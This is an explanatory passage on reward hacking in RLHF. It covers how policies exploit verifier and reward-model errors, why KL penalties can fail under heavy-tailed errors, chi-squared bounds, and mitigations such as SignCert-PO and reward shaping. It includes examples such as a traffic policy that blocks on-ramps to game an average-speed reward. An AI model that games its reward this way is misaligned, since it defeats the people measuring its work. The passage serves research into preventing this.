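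A reward of ordinary size can still be wrong. If a check mistakenly passes one of eight wrong answers, that answer scores 2.65, the highest score possible. Checks can also fail correct answers. In Kim's experiments on competition mathematics, an answer the program could not parse earned 0, even if a person would have marked it correct. If that happens to one of eight correct answers, it scores −2.65. A median baseline cannot distinguish a false pass from a true one, because both are recorded as 1.

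Random mistakes cause less harm than these scores suggest. Suppose a check passes 1% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, regardless of what they contain. A correct answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.01, so the average advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to 0.89 but stays positive. Random flips do not change the minimizer of a symmetric loss for the same reason. Progress can still be slow on a very hard problem. If the policy solves it once in 1,000 attempts, about 92% of the answers that pass are wrong, although they will usually be wrong in different ways.

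If the check always passes the same wrong answer, its errors no longer cancel. The policy receives a full reward each time it gives that answer, and training makes the answer more common. A policy can therefore end up finding and repeating wrong answers that the check accepts.

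## Can the choice of loss stop a policy from exploiting reward errors?

A reward model's loss averages its errors over a fixed collection of outputs. Training a policy on the model's scores then shifts the outputs towards those that score highest, including those that score high by mistake. The reward model's errors cause this shift, so a mistake that was rare in training can become common. Record-breaking weather may also fall where a forecasting model is weak, but the weather does not depend on the model's errors.

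### How one rare error takes over

Suppose a language model has 10,000 equally likely answers to a prompt. The reward model scores 9,999 of them correctly and overrates the last by 100. This error adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the MAE and 100²/10,000 = 1 to the MSE. A random test set of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. If the correct scores all lie close together, a policy that maximises the score will always give the overrated answer. On that policy's answers, the MAE rises to 100 and the MSE to 10,000.

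If an overrated answer appeared in the training data with a correct label, squared error would put more weight than absolute error on correcting its predicted reward, but neither loss can correct that of an answer that never appeared.

Developers usually discourage large moves with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

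KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all answers y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a policy that always gives the overrated answer, the sum has one term, log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2 nats. Training maximises

average score − β × KL

where β is the price of a nat. Moving entirely to the flawed answer gains 100 and costs 9.2β, so it beats staying put whenever β is below 10.9. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. If the other answers all score 0, the flawed one gets 1.5% of the probability at β = 20, 69% at β = 10, and nearly all of it at β = 5.

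KL divergence measures only how much the probabilities change, so the penalty would be the same for an answer that exploits a reward error as for an excellent answer that was equally rare.

### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) relates a reward model's test error to regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. The paper proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow a policy with high regret.

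The two results are compatible. If every answer has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, an MAE of 0.0001 means that no answer's score is off by more than 1, so the highest-scoring answer is at most 2 worse than the best. But the same MAE allows an answer with a probability of one in a million to be overrated by 100. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, nearly all of them very unlikely, so an MAE low enough to rule out such errors is hard to reach.

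Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises changes to the policy. In the example, making the flaw 100 times rarer divides its contribution to the MAE and MSE by 100, but the KL divergence needed to exploit it rises only from 9.2 to 13.8 nats.

### When a KL penalty fails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty is enough to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a.

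If the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can provably have an average score as high as we like while its KL divergence from the original policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

1. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant.
2. Those answers score more than t, so they add at least c/t × t = c to the average score.
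3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p was the original probability of exceeding t.
4. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

The table applies this to three distributions with c = 10. The average score rises by 10 to 15 in each case. The power law here exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the exponential distribution does so with probability e^(−t).

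| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

In the last row, the power-law policy behaves exactly like the original 99.9% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change if the KL divergence is close to zero. So if true value is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous score and be no better than the original.

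Light-tailed errors can give a much better result. If the true value V and the error X are independent and normal, with standard deviations s_V and s_X, multiplying probabilities by exp((V + X)/β) raises the average of V by s_V²/β and that of X by s_X²/β. When the standard deviations are equal, half of any increase in the score is an increase in true value. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

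The heavy-tailed result shows that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They note that the score and the divergence may well both grow, and that the true value may grow with them.

The good result for light tails depends heavily on the errors being independent of the true value V. Kwa and colleagues warn of this with an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes normal errors with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but no errors elsewhere. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the extreme scores come from middling answers, so selecting for ever higher scores never brings the average true value above 1. The reward model's accuracy on the best answers is part of the reason,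 because errors push the scores of middling answers above theirs.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

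They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that they did not fit a standard model of the tail or check whether the estimate was stable. Its formula for the precision of such a fit gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the tail index if we use the top 1% of 16,000 scores and the true index is zero, as it is for an exponential tail. Any positive index means a heavy tail, so a sample of that size could easily miss a mildly heavy one.

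Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. But light tails do not prevent exploitation. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent.

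*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) measured one such dependence. It scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. If half of all answers are correct, then 64% of those scoring above 2 are correct, but only 26% of those above 4 and 1% of those above 6. A test for heavy tails would not detect this problem, because both distributions are normal.

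In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger selection. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows mathematically that extra samples make the chosen answer worse beyond some n if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, but keep helping, slowly, if the errors are normal and do not depend on quality. In the normal case, if the true reward has an upper limit, the remaining shortfall from that limit is roughly proportional to 1/√(log n), so halving the shortfall at n = 100 requires raising n to about 100 million.

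### Penalising the square of the change

The chi-squared divergence, used earlier to compare training inputs with deployment inputs, can also compare two policies. A policy that always gives the overrated answer has a KL divergence of 9.2 but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself.

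Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that a limit on chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from reward errors. Let u be the reward model's score and v the true reward, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the original policy, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. Then

u = rv + √(1 − r²) w

where w also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with v. By the same inequality that limited the error after a covariate shift, the new policy's average of w is at most √χ². Rearranging gives

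true gain ≥ [score gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r

with both gains measured in standard deviations. The bound holds for heavy tails as long as the variances are finite, and it does not require independent errors. It does require that the new policy never does anything the original policy never did.

In the worked example, suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the error, so r is 0.71. For a policy that always gives the overrated answer, the bound subtracts 70.7 from a score gain of 70.7, which leaves a guaranteed gain of zero. The true gain is also zero if that answer is of average quality. The bound suggests a penalty of √χ² multiplied by the score's standard deviation and √(1 − r²). When errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true reward, the product of the last two factors is the reward model's RMSE, which is 1 here. The penalty can therefore be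 smaller when the reward model has a lower squared error on the original policy's outputs.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this guarantee weak against the worst possible reward. They optimise directly for the least favourable true reward with correlation r, and obtain

true gain ≥ r × (score gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (score gain)²)

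In their experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method. The next table gives both bounds for best-of-n sampling with r = 0.9 and normally distributed scores. The last column shows the true gain if the true rewards and errors are also normal.

| Answers sampled | KL | χ² | Score gain | Guaranteed, Laidlaw | Guaranteed, Liu | True gain if all is normal |
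|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 31 | 2.34 | None | None | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 3.24 | None | None | 2.92 |

Guarantees that cover every possible pattern of error are conservative. Both guarantees no longer hold by 64 samples, although the answers would keep improving with more samples if the errors were well behaved.

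### Experiments with chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings, each with a flawed reward for training and a separate true reward for evaluation. In one setting, a traffic simulation, the flawed reward was average speed. A policy trained without a penalty learned to block motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

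In tasks with many steps, small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations. A policy that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin each time may differ little in each action but leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore compared the usual penalty on actions with penalties on occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each situation. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

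| Setting | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Best KL on occupancy | Best χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

For glucose and the pandemic, most of the improvement came from penalising occupancy, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less. In the fifth setting, a chatbot, each reply is a single decision, so penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions. The chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the original policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Chi-squared's lead over KL is smaller than the spread between KL runs. The researchers chose each penalty's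 strength using the true reward, which a developer usually cannot observe.

The occupancy divergence cannot be calculated from a formula, so it must be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the situations one policy encounters from those the other encounters, and use its output to estimate the probability ratios. They alternate between updating this network and updating the policy. These estimates are likely to be least reliable in situations the original policy rarely encounters, which is where the penalty matters most.

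Zhang, Li and colleagues tested language models with rewards they had made heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign, which preserved the ranking of answers but made the extremes larger. Quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty, because all the penalties had the same coefficient and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence.

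### Discounting updates that might point the wrong way

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy learns from it. In group-based training such as GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. A reward error that flips the sign of this advantage pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

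Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip each sign. That layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features, h. The smallest change that flips the sign of answer j is

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

where Aⱼ is the advantage and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 0.5, with features at distances 1 and 5 from the average. Their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3, and the second becomes −0.5, so training now discourages that answer. The program resets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of answers has Δ below it.

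The table shows the percentage of each policy's answers that a stronger judge preferred to a reference answer. Dr. GRPO is the same training method without the discount.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
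| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On instructions, ordinary training made both models worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a rival method that changes how the reward model is trained did best, at 78.3%. On summaries with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had little preference data. It took about as long per step as Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues used the same judge's verdicts to choose each method's settings, so the results show what SignCert-PO can do when someone can check the true reward.

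SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues set β to 0.001, a tenth of its usual value, quality collapsed with and without the discount. The formula suggests one reason. Because Aⱼ is a weighted sum of the differences hⱼ − h̄, Δⱼ depends only on the angle between those differences and the reward model's weights, not on how large the differences are. An answer that exploits the model by moving straight along the direction it rewards therefore gets the largest possible Δ, and the method discounts it least. The researchers acknowledge that their method targets only errors of sign, although errors of size also matter, as in the earlier group with one reward of 100.

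### What a test set, a cap and a penalty can each achieve

Squared error on a test set measures the quantity used in the chi-squared bound. In a related result, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds that the best reward achievable by selecting among sampled answers depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on how often the original policy produces good answers. But the test set must contain the flaw to measure it, so fresh outputs from the policy during training are more useful than answers from the original policy. Once the overrated answer makes up 5% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including it, compared with 1% for 100 answers from the original policy. People still have to judge those outputs correctly.

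A bounded reward limits how much a policy can gain from any one error. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score through a sigmoid, which gives a value between 0 and 1. An answer overrated by 100 then gets a reward of almost 1, while an answer with the same score as the reference gets 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the policy would still choose the overrated answer. A KL penalty with weight β prevents any answer from becoming more than e^(1/β) times as common as before. At β = 0.2 that factor is 148, so an overrated answer that started at 0.01% of outputs can reach at most 1.5%, but the same limit applies to an excellent answer that started out equally rare.

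A cap on rewards, like the reward clipping in DQN, does harm if extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent's huge gains and losses.

A penalty on policy change keeps the policy where the reward model has been tested, and better data allows a weaker one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled true rewards as normal and found that the largest possible gain is about

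σ√(2 × min(KL, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √(log M), although growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

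The need for a KL penalty also depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overrating such answers. The policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one under the original reward model, but did better without the penalty under the pessimistic model.
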